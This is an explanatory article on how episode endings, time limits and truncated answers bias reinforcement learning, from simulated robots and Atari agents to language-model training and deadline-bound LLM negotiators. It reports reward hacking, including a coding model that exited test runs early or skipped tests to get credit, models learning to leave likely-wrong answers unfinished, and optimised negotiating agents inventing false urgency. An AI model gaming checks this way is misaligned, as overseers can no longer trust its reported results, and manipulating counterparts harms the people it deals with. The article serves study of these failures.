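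| Reward per step | Playing on forever | Ending on the next step | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −100 | −1 | End at once |
| +1 | +100 | +1 | Never end |

Designers usually subtract a point per step so that the agent will reach a goal quickly. Suppose a robot can also end the episode by falling over, and the goal is 50 steps away. Walking there loses about 39.5 points after discounting, while falling immediately loses 1. The reward for reaching the goal has to exceed about 63 points to make the walk worthwhile, and has to be higher still while the robot is clumsy and likely to fall on the way. If the robot instead gains a point per step, the reward for a goal that ends the episode has to exceed 99 points, or the robot does better to stay away from it.

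In a task of fixed length, adding 2 points to every reward would raise all totals equally and leave the best behaviour unchanged. When the agent can influence the length, the same change can turn an agent that quits into one that never finishes. (A time limit used only for training doesn't cause this, provided the program bootstraps at the cutoff.)

Some designers use the effect deliberately. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to perform physical skills, ends the episode when a character falls. The character earns no reward for the time that remained, which discourages falling. Ending the episode also keeps the early training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

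*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) trains an agent to choose ventilator settings and rewards it for ventilator-free days. A single reward at the end of the episode was hard to size because a large one outweighed the short-term rewards, and the agent did not connect a small one with its earlier decisions. Rewarding the agent at every step solves that problem but would normally make it prefer longer episodes. The researchers could do this safely because the reward for ventilator-free days shrinks to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. Their reward for the patient's survival does not shrink, so they could not give it at every step.

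The bias can also appear when a person stops the agent. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert watches a robot and stops it when something goes wrong. The researchers wanted the robot to need fewer stops while staying close to its existing policy. When they treated each stop as a termination, the robot learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when they set the added reward for interventions to zero, because a stop still cut off any reward the robot could have received afterwards. They now treat a stop as a truncation.

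### The same bias in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the designer supplies an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. A common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent gets a higher reward for actions with a higher D, so it learns to behave like the expert.

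Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the formula for turning D into a reward can matter as much as the demonstrations.

| Reward formula | Possible values | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Keep the episode going |
| log D | Never positive | End the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either sign | End early, mainly at the start of training |

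An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D starts low and the last formula, though it looks neutral, gives mostly negative rewards early in training. The agent may then learn to end the episode before it has learned anything about the task.

A small example from the paper shows how the first formula goes wrong. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Going back earns nothing, because the expert never does it. The move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30 each time, and the move to the goal earns about 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the totals are

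expert: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77

agent: 0.30 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.30 + 0.99³ × 0.48 ≈ 1.06.

The detour scores higher than the expert's route, which the agent is supposed to imitate, and with these rewards another loop would raise the total again. The expert's route would score higher only with a discount factor below about 0.73, far lower than researchers normally use.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave D = 0.5 for every action. The reward was therefore the same positive number at every step and carried no information about the expert. Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score because staying upright is much of the task. An agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly scored lower.

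The same formula did not work on tasks that reward speed, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the always-positive reward, the agent completely failed to learn what the demonstrators were doing.

The repair is to let the discriminator judge the ending too. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial state after every real termination, marked by an extra input, where the agent stays forever. The discriminator scores this state like any other. If experts regularly reach the goal and the agent does not, the state looks typical of an expert and earns a high reward. If only the agent falls over, it earns a low one. With a learned reward of r_end per step, everything after the ending is worth

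γ × r_end / (1 − γ),

or 99 × r_end at γ = 0.99. An ending can now be worth as much as a long life, or cost as much. The team let ordinary training work out this value, because inserting the formula directly was much less stable. With the repair, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the repair turns a task that ends into one that runs forever, and that the programmer has to modify each environment to add the extra state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies "survival bias" and "termination bias", and argues that rewards that can be positive or negative overcome both. This is simpler, but Kostrikov and colleagues had found that agents still ended episodes early with such a reward, so changing the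 reward formula alone is probably not always enough.

A tester can easily miss the bias, since it improves the score whenever it suits the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, therefore includes a pair that differ only in their rewards. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for each step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the −1 task and badly in the +1 task, and the reverse is true of one biased towards survival.

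### A death that pays and a game that never ends

Sometimes a quirk in the game makes one particular ending valuable. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the pursuing Coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent deliberately dies late in Level 1. If it times the death correctly, it repeats part of the level and earns more there than it would on Level 2.

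This choice improves the score of an agent that plays Level 2 badly, but it is a poor one in the long run because an agent that keeps returning to Level 1 gets little practice at Level 2. Saunders and colleagues say that a human player would never get stuck this way. Ending the training episode at each lost life, an older practice, would remove the incentive because the agent could no longer collect points by repeating Level 1.

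The researchers instead tried to prevent deaths on Level 1. A person blocked dangerous moves for the first 4.5 hours of training, and a network trained on that person's decisions then took over. An early version worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found another way to die and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training data, the rate fell to 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

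They also tried penalising deaths without blocking them. The penalty was 15,000 points more than the most an agent could score in an episode, so no score could make up for a death. Deaths became much less frequent but did not stop. The team examined the cause of a similar result in Pong, where the agent seemed to forget what it had learned about the forbidden move once it had stopped making it. Its policy's probability of choosing that move kept drifting between almost zero and 30%.

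An agent can also avoid a bad ending by preventing the game from continuing. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games without a trained policy. It uses a recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tend to rise, then searches for button presses that raise them further.

The program played Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it stacked pieces as fast as possible and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. The program could press pause because Murphy had used the button to get through the menus in the recording.

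In Bubble Bobble, a platform game, pausing was more useful to the program. It paused for about a thousand frames while it searched for a promising continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspects that a paused game looks like modest progress because some memory values, such as the position in the music, keep rising. In Tetris, every continuation led to a loss, so the program never found a better option than staying paused.

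A limit on one resource can encourage a similar stall if waiting doesn't use that resource. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results from programs that evolve through random changes and selection. In one account, a system that evolved repairs for faulty software had a limit on processor time, meant to stop programs that ran too long. The system produced programs that slept forever and never reached the limit, because sleeping uses no processor time.

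### Exploiting an ending and losing through one

The Road Runner agent and the Tetris program did well, or at least avoided a loss, by the measure they were given, but their behaviour was not what the people who set the tasks wanted. By contrast, when KataGo and Rybka mishandled their ending rules, they lost by the measure they were trying to maximise.

One way to tell the two apart is to compare the reward the agent predicted with the reward it received. KataGo's value estimate was wrong when it lost to the pass attack. If an agent ends an episode strangely and receives about the reward it predicted, its estimate is accurate and the problem is in the reward or the rule. More practice with the ending should help KataGo, but it would only make the Road Runner agent better at timing its deaths.

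When two programs play each other, the same ending can be an exploit for one side and a failure for the other. Lehman and colleagues report a case from a graduate class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe, on an infinite board. Most submitted conventional search programs, but one entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution.

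The network's outputs could represent a very wide range of coordinates, so it could place a mark extremely far from the rest of the game. Evolution produced networks that did this immediately, and they won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. A crash counted as a forfeit. A board 100,000 squares on each side has 10 billion squares, far more than a student's computer could store in 1997.

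The distant move was legal but did not help make five in a row. The evolved player benefited from the forfeit rule without representing its opponents' memory, since selection only needed to favour networks that won. The opponents lost because they were written for games that stay in a small area. They could have avoided the crash by storing a list of occupied squares instead of the whole board.

Lehman and colleagues do not give the number of wins. They also chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often.

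### Coding agents that leave the test run early

Language-model agents have since learned to exploit the way software tasks end. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model had to change a code repository so that all the unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) passed. It found a bug that let it exit before all the tests had run and still receive credit. It also found a way to make the software skip tests.

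OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the two exploits affected nearly all the training environments, and that their rates fell sharply once the team fixed the bugs. This drop is consistent with the agent responding to the reward for an early exit, since a general inability to finish the tasks would have persisted after the fixes.

The rapid spread also shows how an unusual ending can become common even when the agent has no opponent. A lucky early exit earned full reward, so training made the next one more likely. Baker and colleagues note that people can easily catch an exploit this widespread because it appears even in a small sample of runs. They also found exploits that worked only on particular problems, which a small sample could easily miss.

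The underlying mistake is treating the absence of a failure as a success. Lehman and colleagues give an older example from the same program-repair system that produced the sleeping programs. The system had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. A stricter scorer would require the expected output, or a recorded pass from every test, and count anything missing as a failure.

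Fixing each bug as it appears may not be enough for more capable agents. In a 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking (earning reward through flaws in a task) becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The company said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

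## How language models are trained on answers cut off at the length limit

The model in OpenAI's coding tasks learned to exit before all the tests had run. Models that reason at length often have the opposite problem, because they reach a length limit before giving an answer. Developers then have to decide what the model should learn from the unfinished text.

### Scoring a group of answers

Reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming mostly uses problems whose solutions a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. The checker scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an answer with reward r gets the advantage

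A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. The same advantage applies to every token in the answer.

Long answers take a lot of computation to generate, so the software stops each one at a maximum length. *PAEC* (2026) describes training with a limit of 3,072 tokens. At first, about a tenth of the answers reached it. The result normally comes at the end of an answer, so an unfinished answer usually has no result to check, and the checker marks it wrong by default.

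Developers can keep this default and penalise unfinished answers, mask them (exclude them from training), or penalise answers gradually as they approach the limit. Masking itself comes in two versions, depending on whether the unfinished answers still count towards the group's average. Take a group of eight answers, of which four are correct, two are wrong and two reached the limit. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the advantages are:

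| Treatment | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mask, but keep in the average | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mask, and leave out of the average | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |

Suppose the reasoning in one of the unfinished answers was correct for thousands of tokens and was cut off a few lines before the solution. Training with the penalty makes every step of that reasoning less likely, as it does for a wrong answer.

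Masking avoids this, but an unfinished answer then has no direct effect on training, so the model learns nothing from it about the limit. This is true whether the answer was nearly done or had been repeating one sentence since the middle. Masking also favors unfinished answers over wrong ones, although both are useless to a user.

Masking still encourages the model to finish overall if the unfinished answers stay in the average, because the advantages of the six finished answers then add up to +2. If the unfinished answers are left out of the average, those advantages add up to zero, so masking no longer encourages finishing.

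GRPO has no value estimate, so it cannot use the remedy for simulated robots, which fills in the missing reward with a prediction.

### DAPO's graded penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, describes a training system for mathematical reasoning that uses both masking and a graded penalty. The system gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, and then adds a term that depends on the answer's length L in tokens:

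- 0, if L is at most 16,384;
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480;
- −1, if L is greater than 20,480.

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, so the penalty grows over the last 4,096. An answer of 19,456 tokens, for example, gets

(16,384 − 19,456) / 4,096 = −0.75.

| Length of answer | Length term | Total if correct | Total if wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
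| 17,408 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 19,456 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| 20,480 (the limit) | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Inside the zone, every 41 extra tokens lower the score by about 0.01. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, regardless of length, so the model never gains by giving a short wrong answer instead of a long correct one. But training compares each answer with the others in its group. If most of the others are correct and short, a long correct answer with a total score of +0.25 is below average, and training makes it less likely.

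The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Masking raised this to 36%, a change unrelated to length brought it to 38%, and the graded penalty brought it to 41%. With two more changes, the full system reached 50%. The team added each technique to the earlier ones, so the graded penalty's 3-point gain might have been different without masking.

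Other developers use a sharp cutoff to shorten answers. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), an answer earns 1 if it is correct and within a fixed length, and 0 otherwise. The paper cites earlier evidence that this rule can give an excellent balance between accuracy and length. The rule penalizes sound reasoning that runs too long, which is useful if the developer wants concise answers but adds noise if the goal is the best possible reasoning.

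### Conflicting results in mathematics

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from masking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which they raised in later stages. At the start of training, about 40% of the answers reached the initial limit.

They point out that, when unfinished answers earn nothing, a model's accuracy on a problem is a product:

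accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers.

A model can therefore improve its score by finishing more often or by reasoning better. For instance, if it finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, it scores 42%. If it finishes 85% and gets 60% of those right, it scores 51%. Something similar happened in the first 100 training steps. Overall accuracy rose because far more answers finished, while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. (This does not have to mean worse reasoning, since the additional finished answers may have come from harder problems.)

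He and colleagues hoped that masking would focus the model on improving its reasoning. When they masked unfinished answers and left them out of the group average, finished answers became more accurate. But the share of unfinished answers rose steadily and overall accuracy fell, which they considered a form of reward hacking. Keeping the masked answers in the average gave results between those of full masking and no masking, as expected from the totals in the eight-answer example.

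The Skywork team then tested the models with a limit of 32K tokens, which few answers reach. All three treatments gave the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Training without masking had the advantage of cutting the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 while keeping accuracy about the same. When the team later raised the training limit, answers grew longer again and accuracy improved, so the early penalty had not permanently stopped the model from reasoning at length. The final Skywork recipe uses no masking.

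Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, reached a different conclusion with another 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on mathematics in four stages and, at each stage, compared masking cut-off answers with penalizing them. About 30% of answers reached the limit at the start of the 8K stage.

| Limit during training | Effect of masking, compared with a penalty |
|---|---|
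| 8K | Clearly helpful |
| 16K | Slightly helpful |
| 24K | Almost none |
| 32K | Harmful |

They explain that a short limit cuts off many good answers, so the penalty adds a lot of noise. A longer limit cuts off fewer good answers, and the answers that still run over are more likely to deserve the penalty. The DAPO team had noticed that extremely long answers often contain gibberish and repetition.

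This explains the trend across the four stages but not the disagreement with Skywork at 8K. The two teams started from different models and used different problems, and either difference could have contributed. The AceReason problems at this stage were fairly easy.

### Selective masking in coding models

Results from coding models suggest that not every unfinished answer should be masked. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) mostly trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an 8K length limit. With full masking, answers quickly grew longer, while performance rose fast, peaked early and then declined.

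Their alternative masks an unfinished answer only if it passes three checks. The evaluator must not have marked it incorrect, its last 128 tokens must differ from the 128 before them, and it must be chosen in a random draw. The token comparison is meant to catch answers stuck in a loop, which still receive a penalty. The random draw leaves some other unfinished answers subject to the penalty, so the model still gets some training on the limit.

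Training with this selective mask was more stable and ended with better performance than training with no masking or full masking. At a masking rate of 30%, answers lengthened about as fast as with full masking, while lower rates gave slower progress but a higher peak.

Li and colleagues also combined selective masking with other changes and compared the result with DAPO's method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. After training with a 4K limit, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 37.7% of the problems within 4K tokens, against 35.9% for DAPO's method. When allowed 8K tokens, the scores were 38.7% and 36.3%. The two methods also differed in how much randomness they used when sampling answers, so the gain cannot be attributed to masking alone.

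Both mathematics teams began with a short limit and lengthened it later. In the AceReason experiments, the 8K stage lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the model then reached 56.7% in the 16K stage. A model that skipped the 8K stage reached 51.8%. Liu and colleagues think the short limit taught the model to compress its reasoning.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that short limits did lasting harm. Their coding models wrote shorter and less varied answers even after the limit was raised, and the harm was greater when the early limit was shorter or lasted longer. Beyond a certain amount of training, the models hardly recovered. A short first stage can save computation and make reasoning more concise, but it is not a safe default for every model.

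### How masking can stop a model from finishing

The clearest evidence of the risk comes from PPO, the algorithm that Pardo and colleagues used for simulated robots. PPO compares each answer's reward with a value estimate instead of a group average. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and tried three treatments:

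- Without masking, the reward repeatedly collapsed during training.
- When they masked unfinished answers for both the policy and the value estimate, the reward of finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. The average reward over all answers stayed low.
- When they masked unfinished answers only for the policy, training was the most stable and reached the highest overall reward.

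The value estimate affects whether training makes a model more likely to finish its answers. Suppose half of the answers to a problem are unfinished and earn 0, while the finished half earn 0.6 on average. A value estimate trained on all the answers predicts their average, 0.3. Finished answers therefore earn 0.3 more than predicted on average, and training makes finishing more likely.

A value estimate trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6. Finished answers now match the prediction on average, so training no longer favors finishing. Zhou and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of PPO with an accurate value estimate, that masking in both places maximises

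E[reward | the answer is finished]

instead of the average reward over all answers. A model can raise this quantity by reasoning better, but it can also do so by leaving unfinished the attempts that would have turned out wrong. In the extreme, a model that finished one answer in a hundred and always got that one right would have a perfect score.

Masking only for the policy restores the incentive to finish, but it did not fully solve the problem. Unfinished answers briefly surged around step 160, and in a separate comparison two of three training runs that used this masking collapsed. When the team also changed how it trained the value estimate on noisy rewards, none of three runs collapsed. Masking in both places increased unfinished answers in mathematics training as well as on the coding problems.

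### Agents stopped in the middle of a task

An agent that uses tools can run out of steps or time as well as tokens. *SWE-Ladder* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, puts all three endings in one category when it adjusts rewards. Developers face the same choice as with single answers, but each run they discard took far more work to produce.

*Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that masks (excludes) a whole run if it exceeds the limit on turns or length, or ends without an answer. The paper reports that such runs made training unstable and argues that penalising them would discourage long exploration. But masking also lets an agent avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by never answering, which creates the same incentive that Zhou and colleagues identified in PPO.

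*SWE-Master* (2026), another project on software repair, gave cut-off runs a reward of zero. Early in training, about 20% of runs used up their budget, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting its repair. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. The researchers checked the abandoned code and found that 24.3% of the cut-off runs had already solved the problem. By these figures, roughly 5% of all runs contained a working repair but received no reward.

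The researchers changed the harness so that it now submits whatever code exists when the budget runs out. A working repair submitted this way earns 0.5, compared with 1 if the agent submits it in time. An agent that is more than 50% sure its repair works therefore does better to submit it than to keep checking until it is stopped, which would earn at most 0.5. The harness also shows the agent how many steps remain after each turn. The project masks only runs that fail for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a server error.

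*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 106 billion parameters that reproduces the experiments in research papers, which can take more than 12 hours. The team had to cut runs short because the tasks were so long, so they trained the agent in stages with timeouts of two, four and six hours. A separate language model scored the code that existed at each timeout against a list of requirements, so unfinished work could earn partial credit.

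| Training completed | Average score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.92 |
| Two-hour stage | 57.29 |
| Four-hour stage | 58.65 |
| Six-hour stage | 62.59 |

Scores on PaperBench, which tests how well agents reproduce published research, rose at every stage, with the largest gain in the last. But the later models had also had more training, and no agent in the comparison was trained with a six-hour timeout from the start, so the results do not show that lengthening the timeout gradually works better than using a long one throughout.

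Partial credit makes a timeout less harmful to learning, because two unfinished runs can earn different rewards. A pass-or-fail test would give both runs zero unless one already passed. But an agent that receives partial credit at a two-hour timeout may learn to do whatever earns points quickly, even if a different plan would give a better result after ten hours.

### Does masking make models worse at finishing after release?

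The Skywork and EasyPPO results show that masking can make a model more likely to run out of budget during training, but none of these experiments directly tests whether it has that effect on a released model. The last stage of the AceReason experiment comes closest, because the researchers tested both versions under two limits. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training at 32K | Limit in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
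|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Penalised | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Penalised | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

If the masked model did worse because it ran out of tokens more often, a longer limit should help it catch up. The gap did shrink in mathematics, from 1.2 points to 0.6 on one contest and from 1.2 to 0.3 on the other. On the newer coding test it stayed at about 3 points, so a shortage of tokens probably does not explain the gap there.

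The gaps in mathematics are also small. The AceReason paper estimates that each 2024 AIME score has a random error of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two scores has an error of about 1 point. The table also shows only how many problems each model solved, and a direct test would have to count the answers each model left unfinished.

Reinforcement learning can make models better at finishing their answers. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of training tasks for language models, reports that training on its tasks reduced unfinished answers from 22.55% to 6.54% under a 32K limit. Training on mathematics or code also reduced them. But these comparisons do not separate the effect of masking cut-off answers from the effect of penalizing them.

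Masking therefore plausibly leaves some models worse at finishing within a limit, but this has not been established. The inference is strongest when masking also removes unfinished answers from the average or value estimate used for comparison. It is weaker for selective masking, and a later training stage that penalises unfinished answers could undo the effect.

Penalizing cut-off answers does not necessarily teach a model to manage a length budget. A model trained under one fixed limit may only learn to write answers that fit that limit, and then run over when a user sets a tighter one. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether cut-off answers are masked, and test both under several limits, with and without telling them how much of the budget remains.

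## Language-model negotiators and the clock

A language model can in principle count the tokens or turns it has used, since they are all in its context, but it cannot tell how much time has passed unless the harness adds that information to the text. This matters most when an agent bargains against a deadline, because both sides can lose a deal they would have accepted if time runs out.

### A job contract in four to six minutes

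In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. The two must agree on seven issues, including salary, starting date and vacation, and each has a private table of what every option is worth to it. On its turn, an agent can propose a contract, accept the other side's latest proposal, or walk away and take an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

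The tables reward trading because the manager cares a lot about an early start and little about vacation, while the candidate has the opposite priorities. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 2,600 points. If the manager gets the earliest start and the candidate gets the longest vacation, each gets 4,000.

The agents have 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Each message uses up the time it would take to speak at 150 words a minute, plus the time the model takes to write it. If time runs out, there is no deal. Both agents know the total time and the speaking rate. The average message is 93 words and would take 37 seconds to speak, so a 240-second negotiation has room for about six messages.

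In one condition, the agents learn only the total time, once, at the start. In the other, every incoming message also begins with the time left, such as "137 seconds left". The main results are for the chat version of GPT-5.1, which ran ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations in each cell:

| Time limit | Deals when told only the total | Deals when told the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 | 8 |
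| 300 seconds | 1 | 33 |
| 360 seconds | 11 | 56 |
| All | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages in total, the agents reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations. In all five failures, an agent chose its outside offer. The timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, so the agents had a similar number of chances to agree. The comparison is not exact, since long messages don't use up a turn limit faster than short ones, but the results make it unlikely that the agents were unable to negotiate.

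### Good offers that nobody accepted

The countdown barely changed what the agents offered. The last proposal in a negotiation was worth 19,476 points to the two sides together without the countdown and 19,454 with it. The agents also used about the same number of words, but the share of messages that accepted an offer rose from 0.6% to 4.5%.

Sehgal and colleagues found that showing agents the time left made the odds of acceptance 6.4 times as high, after adjusting for the time limit and each offer's value to the recipient. In the same analysis, an extra 1,000 points for the recipient doubled the odds, so showing the time left had about the same effect as improving the offer by 2,600 points.

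So the agents went wrong mainly when deciding whether to accept. On average, the last proposals were worth more than twice the 9,000 points the two outside offers provided together. Many of the failed negotiations probably ended while one agent was still asking for improvements to an acceptable contract.

The agents could have estimated the time left, unlike the simulated robots, which had no clock in their inputs. They had access to the whole conversation and knew that 150 words a minute is 2.5 words a second. After four average messages, or 372 words, about 149 seconds have passed. In a 240-second negotiation, that leaves time for two more messages, and slightly less time once the model's own writing time is included.

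### Urgency, reminders and instructions to keep time

Several follow-up tests examined why the countdown helps. In one, each incoming message began with the same line, which gave no numbers but said that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. Agents made more deals with this line than with the real countdown, most clearly at 360 seconds. They may therefore see how much time is left and still fail to act on it, so not knowing the exact time isn't always the problem.

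There were two further tests, from May 2026. One repeated the total time at every turn, and the other told the agents to work out the time left before replying. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. The baselines differ slightly because Sehgal and colleagues ran a new one for each test.

| Model | Change tested | Total given once | With the change | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
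| GPT-4.1 | Total repeated | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1 (chat) | Total repeated | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.1 (chat) | Told to track time | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Total repeated | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to track time | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Repeating the deadline helped two models a little and the third not at all. If the agents had merely lost track of the deadline as the conversation grew, the reminders should have closed most of the gap.

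The second test weakens the idea that models can't keep time. The chat version of GPT-5.1 did better with its own time estimate than with a countdown, even though the formula in its instructions left out the time it spent writing. The instructions also told it to choose its strategy based on the estimate, which may have helped as much as calculating the estimate did.

GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when told to track time. The instruction did much more harm when the researchers removed the speaking delay. The model then reached a deal in 21%, 52% and 60% of negotiations at the three time limits, compared with 95 to 98% without the instruction. This may be because the extra reasoning used up real time.

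The first version of the paper described "a systematic lack of LLM time awareness". The latest version claims only that adapting to a deadline is fragile and depends on the model and on how the harness presents the time.

Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, found a similar fragility in small models that only had to say whether a deadline had passed. The prompt stated both the deadline and the time elapsed. Three models answered every question correctly when the wording was conversational, but their accuracy fell by 25 to 62.5 percentage points when the prompt demanded a structured yes or no. With only eight scenarios, a 25-point drop means two more wrong answers, and scoring was also stricter in the structured test.

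### How much depends on the model and the deadline

In nine of ten model configurations, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. GPT-4.1, which does no separate reasoning before it replies, did best, rising from 44.7% to 72.0%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning turned off stayed at about 31% with or without the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in any setting.

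Some models hardly had time to bargain. The standard version of GPT-5.1 went from 0.3% to only 2.7%. It wrote more than 200 words per message, so its negotiations averaged fewer than three messages. GPT-5 negotiations had about as few because the model reasoned at length before each message. For these models, a low score is weak evidence about whether they can track time. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

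A second scenario, in which a start-up hires an animator, was much harder. With limits of 360 to 480 seconds, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from zero to between 3% and 5%. The change is in the same direction as before, but there were too few deals to show much.

The main result holds without the simulated speaking speed. In that setting, the countdown raised the success rate of the chat version of GPT-5.1 from 1% to 84% with a 30-second limit and from 83% to 96% with a 60-second limit. At 120 seconds or more, nearly every negotiation succeeded even without the countdown. The countdown matters when there is just enough time to agree, so a test with a generous deadline would miss the problem.

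Sehgal and colleagues did not test people under the same conditions. The experiment also gives no direct evidence about an opponent who uses the deadline to pressure the other side, since both sides ran the same model with the same information and both normally lost if time ran out.

### How a stalling opponent could gain

Suppose an early agreement would give the opponent s points, a last-minute offer would give it x, and no deal would leave it with d. If the partner accepts the last-minute offer with probability p, stalling pays when

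p × x + (1 − p) × d > s.

An opponent that could get 50 points by agreeing early might plan to demand 80 at the end instead. If it gets nothing without a deal, this plan does better on average than agreeing early only if its partner accepts more than 62.5% of the time. A partner that sees the clock might accept that often, because a bad deal can still be better than none. A partner that can't see the clock will probably make a counteroffer and let time run out, which hurts both sides. Not seeing the clock therefore gives some protection against a last-minute ultimatum.

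It gives none if the opponent is content with no deal. For example, a supplier's old, expensive contract might stay in force until the customer signs a new one. If the old contract is worth 60 points to the supplier and a new one only 50, the supplier gains by talking until the deadline, even if p is zero. The customer should turn to another supplier while there is time, but an agent without a clock may go on haggling. Language models seem prone to this. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they took 2.98 rounds on average where the theory predicted 1.25, partly because they kept arguing about the price after settling the quantity.

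The opponent can also say that time is nearly up, whether or not it is, and an agent without its own clock can't easily check. The urgency test suggests that such a claim could work well, since the urgency line opened the other side's message even when most of the time remained.

Agents do learn to make such claims. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers optimised for profit by a search procedure invented time-limited offers and threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) optimised opponents against six models in bargaining limited to ten turns. The opponents used urgency among other tactics and often got the models to accept deals worse than no deal. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a deadline.

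Giving the agent a clock does not remove every opportunity. Negotiation programs had clocks long before language models, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces formulas that tie each offer to the deadline back to Faratin, Sierra and Jennings in 1998. In a simple version, an agent at time t of a total T has given up a share

(t / T)^(1/β)

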